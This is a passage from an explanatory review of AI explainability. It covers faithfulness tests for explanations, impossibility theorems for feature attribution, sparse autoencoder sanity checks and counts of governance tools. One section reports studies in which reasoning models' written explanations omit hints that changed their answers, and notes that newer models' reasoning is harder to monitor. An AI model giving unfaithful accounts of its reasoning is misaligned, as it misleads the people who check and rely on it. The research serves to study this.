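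Models still need testing, since an explanation can be plausible even when the model is inaccurate. But the most accurate model doesn't necessarily produce the best results. Doctors might make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that they understand. They might also do worse, as in the apartment experiments, where people who could see a simple formula corrected its biggest mistake less often. A trial that measured patients' health with each model would settle this better than an argument about accuracy or readability.

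### Which decisions require reasons

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation for hitting her brother, but not for suddenly starting to dance. Likewise, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine made the decision, but a move in a board game does not. A rule that all AI must be explainable would block useful systems for no good reason.

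One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrest with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that the software can't cause harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. He concedes in a footnote that operators might assume there is no cardiac arrest when the software does not report one. The experiments on over-reliance make that a serious concern, but finding out whether it happens requires testing operators with the software. Explaining its alerts would not help with the cases it missed.

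For decisions that do need reasons, Robbins argues that someone has to judge whether the explanation is acceptable, for instance by rejecting one that mentions an applicant's height or race. To do that, they must already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into ordinary software and would not need machine learning.

This does not follow, because knowing which facts are relevant is different from knowing how much each should count. A lender may know that income and payment history matter without knowing that they are worth 30 and 20 points, plus another 20 in combination. Machine learning can find those numbers using only the inputs the lender has approved, and the result can be a formula that anyone can read. People can also recognise a bad reason, as with the asthma rule, without being able to list every bad reason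 in advance.

Robbins and Rudin would both keep uninterpretable models out of loan decisions. London's argument is about medicine, where doctor and patient both want an accurate diagnosis. But a lender and a refused applicant have different interests, and the applicant has no reason to be satisfied with a low average error rate. Laws in many places also require lenders to give reasons, and better validation would not remove that duty.

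Blackman reviewed the arguments for and against black-box medical AI in 2025 and found a compelling case against systems that act autonomously, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation.

### Whether machines face a double standard

People who demand reasons from machines may be expecting more than humans can provide. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that a loan officer's first impression of an applicant's clothes may influence a decision the officer later explains by citing income. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. In both cases, the stated reasons can be sincere without describing how the person reached the decision.

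Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation for algorithmic decisions, but they object to requiring an account of a model's inner workings. Humans explain themselves in terms of beliefs, goals and the few considerations that mattered most, without describing their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think a similar level of explanation should be enough for AI. A stricter standard might lead regulators to block systems that make better decisions than people do.

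There is some evidence that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, as participants did in three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022). According to Young (2022), who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

That would explain the double standard, but there may still be good reasons for one. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor sent it the wrong angle. The everyday explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would be true, but investigators also needed to know that the design relied heavily on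 one sensor, so that engineers could change it. People design software, so they are responsible for how it works in a way that they aren't for another person's brain.

The crash shows that investigators and engineers sometimes need technical explanations, but not that passengers or loan applicants do. It is therefore compatible with much of what Zerilli and colleagues say about the people a decision affects.

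Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that the hidden parts of human thinking are at least familiar. They evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. A model could therefore discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for, and still give reasons as plausible as a person's. Hill probably makes human judgement sound safer than it is, since familiar prejudices have done enormous harm. But the possibility of unfamiliar errors is a good reason to examine models more closely, especially when one model decides thousands of applications.

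A model is also easier to examine closely than a person. A lender can rerun an application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the score differs, but a loan officer asked to decide again would still remember the original application.

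## Whether explanations describe the model correctly

Rerunning a loan application with one entry changed shows directly what a model does. LIME slopes, Shapley values, heatmaps and written reasons are statements about the model, and they can be false. How often they are false matters for every purpose explanations are meant to serve. An applicant gains little by disputing a reason the model never used, a loan officer can't use that reason to judge the model's advice, and an engineer who believes it may repair the wrong part of the model. Rudin's argument for readable models also relies heavily on the fact that explanations can be wrong.

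### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing or if it resembles the reasons they would give. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness, because people often find a language model's explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

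Comparing an explanation with expert opinion therefore tests only its plausibility. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that cause an outcome in the world from those that drive a model's prediction. If a flawed pneumonia model uses bone density to guess a patient's age, a heatmap that highlights the bones, as in the chest X-ray experiment, is a good explanation of the model's prediction, even though it may look like a bad explanation of the diagnosis.

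Researchers have to test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a large network's outputs. They have no agreed way to do this. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality. They also cite several studies that found many popular measures unreliable.

### Removing the inputs an explanation ranks highest

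If an explanation correctly ranks an input as important, removing that input should change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked inputs, which should be large if the ranking is faithful. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs, which should be small.

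The loan applicant with all three advantages scores 100, and removing an input means setting its entry to 0. Removing income lowers the score to 50, removing the clean history to 60, and removing the permanent job to 90. An explanation that ranks income first and the job last passes this test. Keeping only income and history gives a score of 90, so those two inputs are nearly sufficient.

Removing part of an input is hard to define because software has to put something in the gap, such as a grey patch in a photograph. The result may be unlike anything the model saw in training, which is why *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to removal methods. The output may change because the input is strange, even if the missing part was unimportant. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the top-ranked inputs, which avoids the strange inputs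 but tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

Removal tests are even harder to interpret for language models. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers have deleted every word that expresses it. The explanation may have highlighted the wrong words, or the model may have relied on general knowledge once they were gone. Deleting a comma can also change an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

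### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

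Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of a handwritten digit.

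These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. An engineer who saw the outline of a bird might conclude that the network had learned to look at birds, even though a random network would have produced the same picture.

Randomising several of the model's layers left the bird visible in the integrated gradients map, but changed the signs of the attributions so much that their correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Someone who looked only at the picture would have missed this change.

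Passing the test shows that a method responds to the weights, but not that it describes them correctly. Failing is not conclusive either, because the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. In a picture of a single bird, by contrast, almost any map will show the bird. This result weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but a sharp-looking map is still poor evidence of faithfulness.

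### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a known fault into a model and see whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably relied on artificial cues in images, then tested feature attribution, concept-based methods and rankings of training examples. None of these methods worked well when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also wrongly flagged models that did not use the cue.

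This is a serious problem for developers, who look for faults they don't yet know about. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded that some methods may detect unknown cues.

Other benchmarks measure how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Hesse and colleagues created pictures of artificial birds from separate beaks, wings and other parts. Because the pictures are artificial, researchers can remove a wing without leaving a strange gap. They treat the resulting change in the model's output as the wing's true contribution. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

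Even here, someone has to define the "true contribution". In the loan formula, removing one advantage at a time from the ideal applicant lowers the score by 50, 40 and 10 points. These add up to 100, but an applicant with no advantages scores only 80 points less than the ideal applicant. The one-at-a-time method counts the 20-point interaction twice, once for income and once for history. Shapley values measured from the profile with no advantages are 40, 30 and 10, which add up to 80. The benchmark would compare these with the one-at-a-time figures and mark the first two as 10 points too low, although they correctly divide the 80-point gap. A poor result can therefore mean either that a method is wrong or that it defines contribution differently from the benchmark.

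### When explanation methods disagree

Users who try several methods often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements. One recalled an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

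The researchers then compared six methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001.

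Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as in the loan example, where the correct number for income depended on the neighbourhood or reference point. But users have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations that conflicted. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

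### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in one input. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score.

The paper's main theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the reference data. Linearity means if a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

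The theorem also needs two conditions. The reference data must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another way outside it. Neural networks usually qualify. Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test should flag models that would lower this applicant's score if income rose. Sensitivity is the chance that it flags such a model, and specificity is the chance that it clears a model that would raise the score. Both are measured for the worst case among the possible models. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, and the theorem shows that attributions cannot guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than guessing.

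A model with income as its only input shows why. An applicant who earns £40,000 scores 50, and the reference person, who earns £60,000, scores 70. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be −20, whatever the model does between those two incomes. In one model, the score rises steadily by 1 point per £1,000. In another, it falls to 48 at £42,000 and then climbs to 70. A £2,000 raise increases the applicant's score under the first model and lowers it under the second, but the attribution is −20 in both.

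The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that behaves that way there but changes farther away so that the method produces any chosen attribution. When there are several inputs, the proof can use a model that depends on only one of them. Linearity makes the method treat that input as if it were the only one, and completeness again determines its attribution.

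Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem does not show that attributions usually mislead people. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well explanations revealed the direction of an input's effect and whether the input had much effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed about as well as guessing on images.

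These methods do describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly. In one example, they calculated that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of models that respond to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. This would be easy for a lender but not for an applicant.

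*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when several inputs are correlated, giving each its own score can fail to describe even a very simple model correctly. Scoring the correlated inputs as a group can avoid the problem.

### Questions that explanations can answer

The attribution of −20 correctly measures how far income puts the applicant below the reference person. It misleads only when someone reads it as advice about a raise. A method can be sound for a narrow question if whoever supplies the explanation states that question and the reader doesn't use the answer for a different one.

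Counterfactuals are easier to defend because they are true of the model by construction. The search for one succeeds only when the model gives a different decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can still be useless if it requires a change that the person can't make.

A true explanation may also reveal very little about other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make in other cases. The paper proves that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP and Anchors are uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any size. The same methods become informative when the user knows that the tree is shallow or that the function cannot change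 too quickly.

For example, suppose a refused applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have given them a score of 62, with a pass mark of 60. If the score could take any value at other incomes, the applicant can't be sure that £46,000 would pass. But if the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 1 point per £1,000 of income, every income from £43,000 to £47,000 would pass, other things being equal.

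Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. This partly supports Rudin, but their notion of simplicity is less demanding than readability. For example, a lender might be able to guarantee that a large network's output changes slowly even if no one can read the network.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler baselines

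The same doubts apply to methods that look inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the concepts a network uses, but nobody knows the correct list of concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Four leading types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

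They also tested autoencoders on activations from real language models. For comparison, they trained versions in which an important component stayed at or near its random starting values. The table shows the scores they highlight.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easily features can be labelled | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting chosen concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
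| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores are so close that they are only weak evidence that a trained autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. They don't prove that it has found none, since the partly random versions still learned something, and the random component in one of them could shift a little during training.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues that compared autoencoders with a simpler tool, classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. Autoencoders seemed to do better when they could combine information from a whole text, but their lead shrank once the classifiers could do so too.

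*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which autoencoder features mattered by comparing the attributions of 116 features with the effects of changing each one inside the model. Features with larger attributions tended to have larger effects, but the correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of an attribution did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

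### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can test whether a language model's written explanation is faithful by adding text to the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model judging a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" changes the judgement, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

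Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this idea to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

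Small differences in acknowledgement rates between models mean little, because the rates depend on what researchers count as acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Users may see even less than these rates suggest, because many products show them only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned it in neither. The study identified mentions by searching for keywords, so some of these mentions may not be admissions that the hint affected the answer.

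Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because any short text has to omit most of a large network's computation. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test, such as making the model unlearn one reasoning step and checking whether its answer changed. For some models, more than half of this reasoning passed another test, so the written steps seemed to contribute to the answer.

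They also generated many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints hidden in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts made little difference. The objection is a good reason not to call every explanation that omits something false. But an applicant normally gets one explanation, and calling it incomplete doesn't help them much if it leaves out the factor that changed the decision.

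A different test asks whether explanations help others predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Other language models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured

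gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

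However, 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results show that written explanations are useful evidence about a model, but not reliable enough to establish what caused a particular decision. The predictors were also language models, so the same explanations might help people more or less. The experiments covered models released up to early 2026, and developers have since found the reasoning of some newer models harder to monitor.

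### How much faithfulness each purpose needs

Explanations have to meet the strictest standard when people use them to contest a decision. They must be true of that particular decision and include the factor that settled it. Günther and colleagues note that dishonest providers can manipulate many explanation methods. A counterfactual can meet the standard if someone independent can rerun the model to check it, and a language model's stated reason needs a similar check.

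Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A loan officer who checks a cited payslip, for example, doesn't need to know whether the model used it. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. But an officer who can't check the facts, and accepts the advice because the model's reasoning seems sound, depends on the explanation being faithful.

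Engineers looking for faults can tolerate false leads better than missed faults, so the experiments with planted cues should worry them most. An auditor who certifies that a lender's model ignores race needs stronger evidence than they do. An explanation that shows no reliance on race is not enough unless the auditor has shown that the same method detects such reliance in a model known to have it.

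## What counts of governance tools show about explainability

Governance tools include software that produces explanations, procedures for checking them and training in how to read them. An auditor needs all three to test whether a lender's model relies on race. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, studied a catalogue of 938 governance tools and found that relatively few were meant to support explainability. Two earlier reviews had found that explanation tools were among the most common. The results differ largely because the reviewers collected different kinds of tools and labelled them differently.

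### The 938 entries in the OECD catalogue

Papademas and colleagues took their data from the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public database. On 17 July 2025 it had 938 entries, including 24 trust or quality marks, which are schemes that certify AI systems against set criteria. Each entry has labels for the objectives it supports, such as fairness or privacy. Papademas and colleagues counted these labels without recoding any entries.

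Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability was far less common, as were digital security and environmental sustainability. Explainability was also scarce within each of the catalogue's three types of tool.

| Type | Examples | Most common objectives | Objectives with few tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Software libraries, algorithms, testing platforms | Transparency, robustness, fairness | Explainability, digital security |
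| Procedural | Checklists, risk assessments, template policies | Transparency, fairness, privacy | Explainability, data governance, digital security, sustainability |
| Educational | Courses, training programmes, guides | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human control | Explainability, data governance, digital security, sustainability |

The trust marks also focused on transparency, fairness and robustness, with little on explainability. Few cover a system's design, and most apply when it is being tested or is already in use. That is too late for one of the main choices about explainability, since a lender has to decide whether to use a readable model before building it. But there were only 24 marks, so labelling two or three of them differently could change how the principles rank.

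Papademas and colleagues present their results as a map of the OECD's collection, subject to any selection biases in it. The results don't show how many explanation tools exist elsewhere.

### Two reviews that found many explanation tools

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, searched academic databases and Google for methods that could help developers build ethical machine learning systems. They reviewed 425 sources and arranged the methods in a grid by five ethical principles and the stages of development. The grid had the most methods for explicability at the testing stage, and these were mostly post-hoc explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. They called this pattern "an overreliance on 'explicability'".

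They did not think developers were well equipped to explain their systems, or that statistical methods like LIME and SHAP really help developers give people meaningful explanations. They also found that most of the tools in the grid, whatever principle they addressed, came with little help on how to use them. Even when the code was public, the documentation was often limited and the code took considerable skill to use.

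Two of their choices made explicability look better supplied with tools than explainability alone would have. They defined explicability to include traceability, so it also covered records of a system's data and processes. They also left out much of the technical research on fairness, saying that a decade of work would not fit into one row of a table. Their review is therefore good evidence that many explanation methods existed by 2019, but it can't show whether they outnumbered fairness methods.

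Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, also found that explainability was one of the few issues with many tools. Prem reclassified 106 references that Morley and colleagues had already collected, counting them by issue and by type of tool, so the finding is not independent confirmation. The most common category was general ethics, with 27 references. The table shows six of the more specific issues. A reference can appear in more than one column, and some references proposed other types of tool.

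| Issue | All references | Algorithms | Software | Conceptual frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness | 21 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Explainability | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Accountability | 12 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Transparency | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Prem's lists, explainability had the most software references and tied with fairness for algorithms, but it had only one conceptual framework. Of the 18 explainability references, 17 proposed an algorithm or software. None proposed a checklist, a process model, a guideline, a standard, an audit or a training course, while privacy had five references of these kinds and fairness had three. The numbers are small, and some of the general ethics references may also cover explanation. Still, the counts suggest that researchers had written plenty of code for producing explanations but few instructions for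 organisations that wanted to use it.

Almost the whole order of Prem's list differs from that of the OECD catalogue. Transparency and robustness were near the bottom of Prem's list and near the top of the OECD's, so the disagreement extends beyond explainability. Part of the reason is that Prem classified datasheets, which document a training dataset, and model cards, which document a trained model, as accountability tools. Papademas and colleagues, by contrast, treat documentation as a typical way to support transparency.

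### How a tool gets into the catalogue

The OECD defines a tool as almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from computer code to employee workshops. Developers and third parties can submit tools to its catalogue, and OECD staff vet the submissions. The OECD also automatically adds popular AI projects from the code-sharing website GitHub, which is the source of most of the catalogue's technical tools.

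A paper that proposes a new explanation method could therefore count in Morley and colleagues' review but be missing from the OECD catalogue. The catalogue would include the method only if it had a popular GitHub project or someone submitted it as a tool. This requirement alone could exclude a large share of explainability work, because most of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed proposed new methods.

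The OECD measures popularity by how many users have bookmarked or copied a project. It describes the cut-off as the 99th percentile in one place and as the 90th percentile for each of its AI principles in another. The choice could change the share of explanation tools in the count. If GitHub had 2,000 fairness projects and 500 explanation projects, taking the top 10% of each group would give 200 and 50, so explanation tools would make up a fifth of the total. With a single cut-off for all projects, their share would depend on how popular each group was, and could range from none to most of the total.

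Neither rule measures how much people use a tool, so an explanation library counts once even if most developers rely on it. Toolkits cause a similar problem, since a cataloguer could reasonably list IBM's AI Explainability 360 as one tool even though it contains eight methods.

The results also depend on when the tools were counted. Morley and colleagues stopped collecting sources in July 2019, six years before the OECD count. The OECD reviews its catalogue twice a year and removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, so an old but useful tool can disappear. New tools may also change the balance. For example, ISO's technical specification on explainability appeared about two months after the date Papademas and colleagues used.

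The OECD displayed 20 more recent entries, from June to August 2026, on the catalogue's front page. None of their short descriptions mentioned explaining a model's outputs, while four mentioned attacking or probing AI systems to find weaknesses. The catalogue is also broad, with entries that include a system that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings and a Greek guide to writing prompts. Twenty short descriptions are a small sample, and a tool may have features that its description leaves out.

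### How labels can create or hide a gap

The OECD uses ChatGPT to describe the projects it finds on GitHub, filling in fields such as the AI principles a tool supports, its purpose and its intended users. People then review the results. Some mistakes are likely to remain, but random ones would probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

Suppose 400 of the 938 tools really support transparency and 100 support explainability. For each objective, the labeller makes the wrong yes-or-no choice 12% of the time. It correctly labels 88 of the 100 explainability tools but also adds the label to about 101 of the other 838, for a total of 189. The same calculation gives about 417 for transparency. The true gap of 300 tools shrinks to 228 because a rare label can be wrongly added to many more tools than it can be wrongly left off.

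Consistent labelling mistakes are more serious. A program that shows which inputs lowered an applicant's score supports explainability because it helps people understand the decision. But if its developers advertise it as a way to make models "transparent", a labeller might classify it under transparency instead. This mistake is more likely because one of the OECD's AI principles covers both transparency and explainability.

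A hypothetical catalogue has 100 tools, each with one label. Ten of the tools labelled "transparency" are programs of this kind, and a second cataloguer relabels them "explainability".

| Objective | First cataloguer | Second cataloguer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 31 | 21 |
| Fairness | 26 | 26 |
| Robustness | 24 | 24 |
| Explainability | 19 | 29 |

Explainability goes from last to first and transparency from first to last, although the tools are the same. Moving one tool from transparency to explainability changes the difference between their counts by two, so moving ten changes it by 20, which is enough to reverse transparency's lead of 12.

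If the catalogue allows several labels per tool, as the OECD's does, the second cataloguer could add "explainability" to the ten programs without removing "transparency". Explainability would then have 29 tools and would still overtake fairness and robustness, but it would remain behind transparency, which would have 31.

One of the four transparency references in Prem's review describes a method for scoring how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output, which is feature attribution. Moving it to explainability would change the totals only slightly, to 19 for explainability and 3 for transparency. Merging the two categories, as the OECD's principle does, would give a total of 22, level with privacy and one ahead of fairness.

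Ten labels would matter much less among 938 tools. If 400 tools had the transparency label and 150 had the explainability label, the true counts would be equal only if the OECD had left the explainability label off 250 tools that should have had it. Random errors would not explain that many omissions, but a habit of labelling explanation tools as transparency tools might. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is unclear, and some of their examples of transparency tools document how models make decisions.

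A fairly small study could test this. Two people, working separately, could take a random sample of entries that have the transparency label but not the explainability label, and judge whether each tool helps someone understand an output or a model's general behaviour. If only a few tools did, the gap would be real, at least within the catalogue. If nearly half did, much of the gap would come from how the tools were labelled.

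### Other inventories

*Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a report for the British government by Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues (2024) at the research institute RAND Europe, identified 233 tools associated with the UK or the US. Of these, 93 dealt with fairness, 74 with accountability and 16 with sustainability. The report's categories include "transparency" and "transparency and explainability", but not explainability alone, so totals based on them cannot show whether explainability lags behind transparency.

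They also found many more technical tools (155) than procedural (87) or educational ones (19), with some tools counted under more than one type. The shortage of training that Papademas and colleagues reported therefore affects trustworthy AI in general, which partly explains the lack of courses on explainability.

Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, started with 169 documents on AI ethics and kept the 39 that offered a practical tool. They sorted the tools by intended user, type and when they applied, but not by ethical principle. They chose not to review all the computational methods for fairness and explainability. Their list includes two fairness toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, but no title mentions explainability or interpretability.

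Titles are only a rough guide, since a general checklist may well include a question about whether a system can explain its decisions. But the list fits the pattern in Prem's data. Reviewers find many explanation tools when they include research methods, but few specifically about explanation when they look for tools that organisations can follow step by step.

### Which version of the claim survives

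There are many tools for explaining AI, so the claim that they are scarce is false in its broadest form. Morley and colleagues had found a wide choice of methods by 2019, and researchers have published many more since. A lender that wants to calculate Shapley values or search for counterfactuals can find software to do it.

In July 2025, fewer entries in the OECD catalogue had the explainability label than the transparency, fairness or robustness label. This count covers only one collection on one day and depends on the OECD's labels.

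Organisations seem to have fewer ready-made procedures and courses for explainability than for transparency, fairness or privacy. The popularity cut-off on GitHub cannot explain this difference, because the automatic search adds only technical tools. Prem's lists, which come from a different collection, show the same pattern for fairness and privacy. The evidence is only moderate, because Prem's numbers are small and the OECD may have labelled some explanation procedures as transparency tools.

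The case for a shortage of technical tools is weaker. Papademas and colleagues found few such tools in the OECD catalogue, but Prem found more software for explainability than for any other specific issue. The cut-off, the labels and the six years between the two collections could each explain some of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

Even a perfect count would not show whether existing tools are good enough. Gunashekar and colleagues found little evidence that anyone formally assesses tools for trustworthy AI after people start using them. Ten more attribution libraries would raise the total for explainability, but a lender might benefit more from one well-tested template for explaining to applicants why it refused them and which comparison it used.

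## Why toolkits may offer less for explainability

A lender that searched the OECD catalogue for such a template in July 2025 would have found few procedures for explainability. Papademas and colleagues suggest five possible reasons. Explaining a complex model is technically hard, while bias and robustness are easier to measure. An explanation often has to fit one particular setting. Organisations find it easier to publish information than to make decisions understandable, and regulators and the public have pressed harder about bias. These are conjectures, and counting tools can't show which are right. The growth of chatbots and AI agents may be another cause, because older explanation software doesn't suit them. The contents of toolkits and official guidance offer some evidence about each of these possible causes.

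### What three official guides expect

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 to help companies assess their AI systems against a set of principles, which now number eleven. The current *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from May 2025, lists steps for each principle and the evidence a company should keep. It has two steps for explainability and eleven for fairness. An interactive version on the AI Verify Foundation's website has 15 checks for transparency, 10 for robustness, 6 for fairness and 1 for explainability.

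For one explainability step, the company runs software to calculate how much each input contributes to the model's outputs, then files the results. For the other, it shows that it prefers models that are easier to explain, or records why it chose another kind. A lender could therefore complete both without giving anyone an explanation they understand. For fairness, the company chooses a metric, compares error rates across groups, and checks after launch whether the metric has crossed a set limit.

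The difference is a little smaller than the headings suggest. One transparency step is to tell people which factors led to a decision, as in "You are being shown this product because you bought this item." That is an explanation, so another cataloguer might have counted it as a third explainability step.

In the US, NIST's voluntary playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework suggests 11 actions under explainability and interpretability and 24 under fairness. For fairness, it names metrics such as demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a favourable outcome. It also suggests that organisations define acceptable differences between groups and decide what to do if a model exceeds them.

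For explainability, NIST recommends readable models where possible. It suggests testing explanations for fidelity and consistency, and asking users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. It does not suggest setting a minimum standard. NIST plans to update the playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

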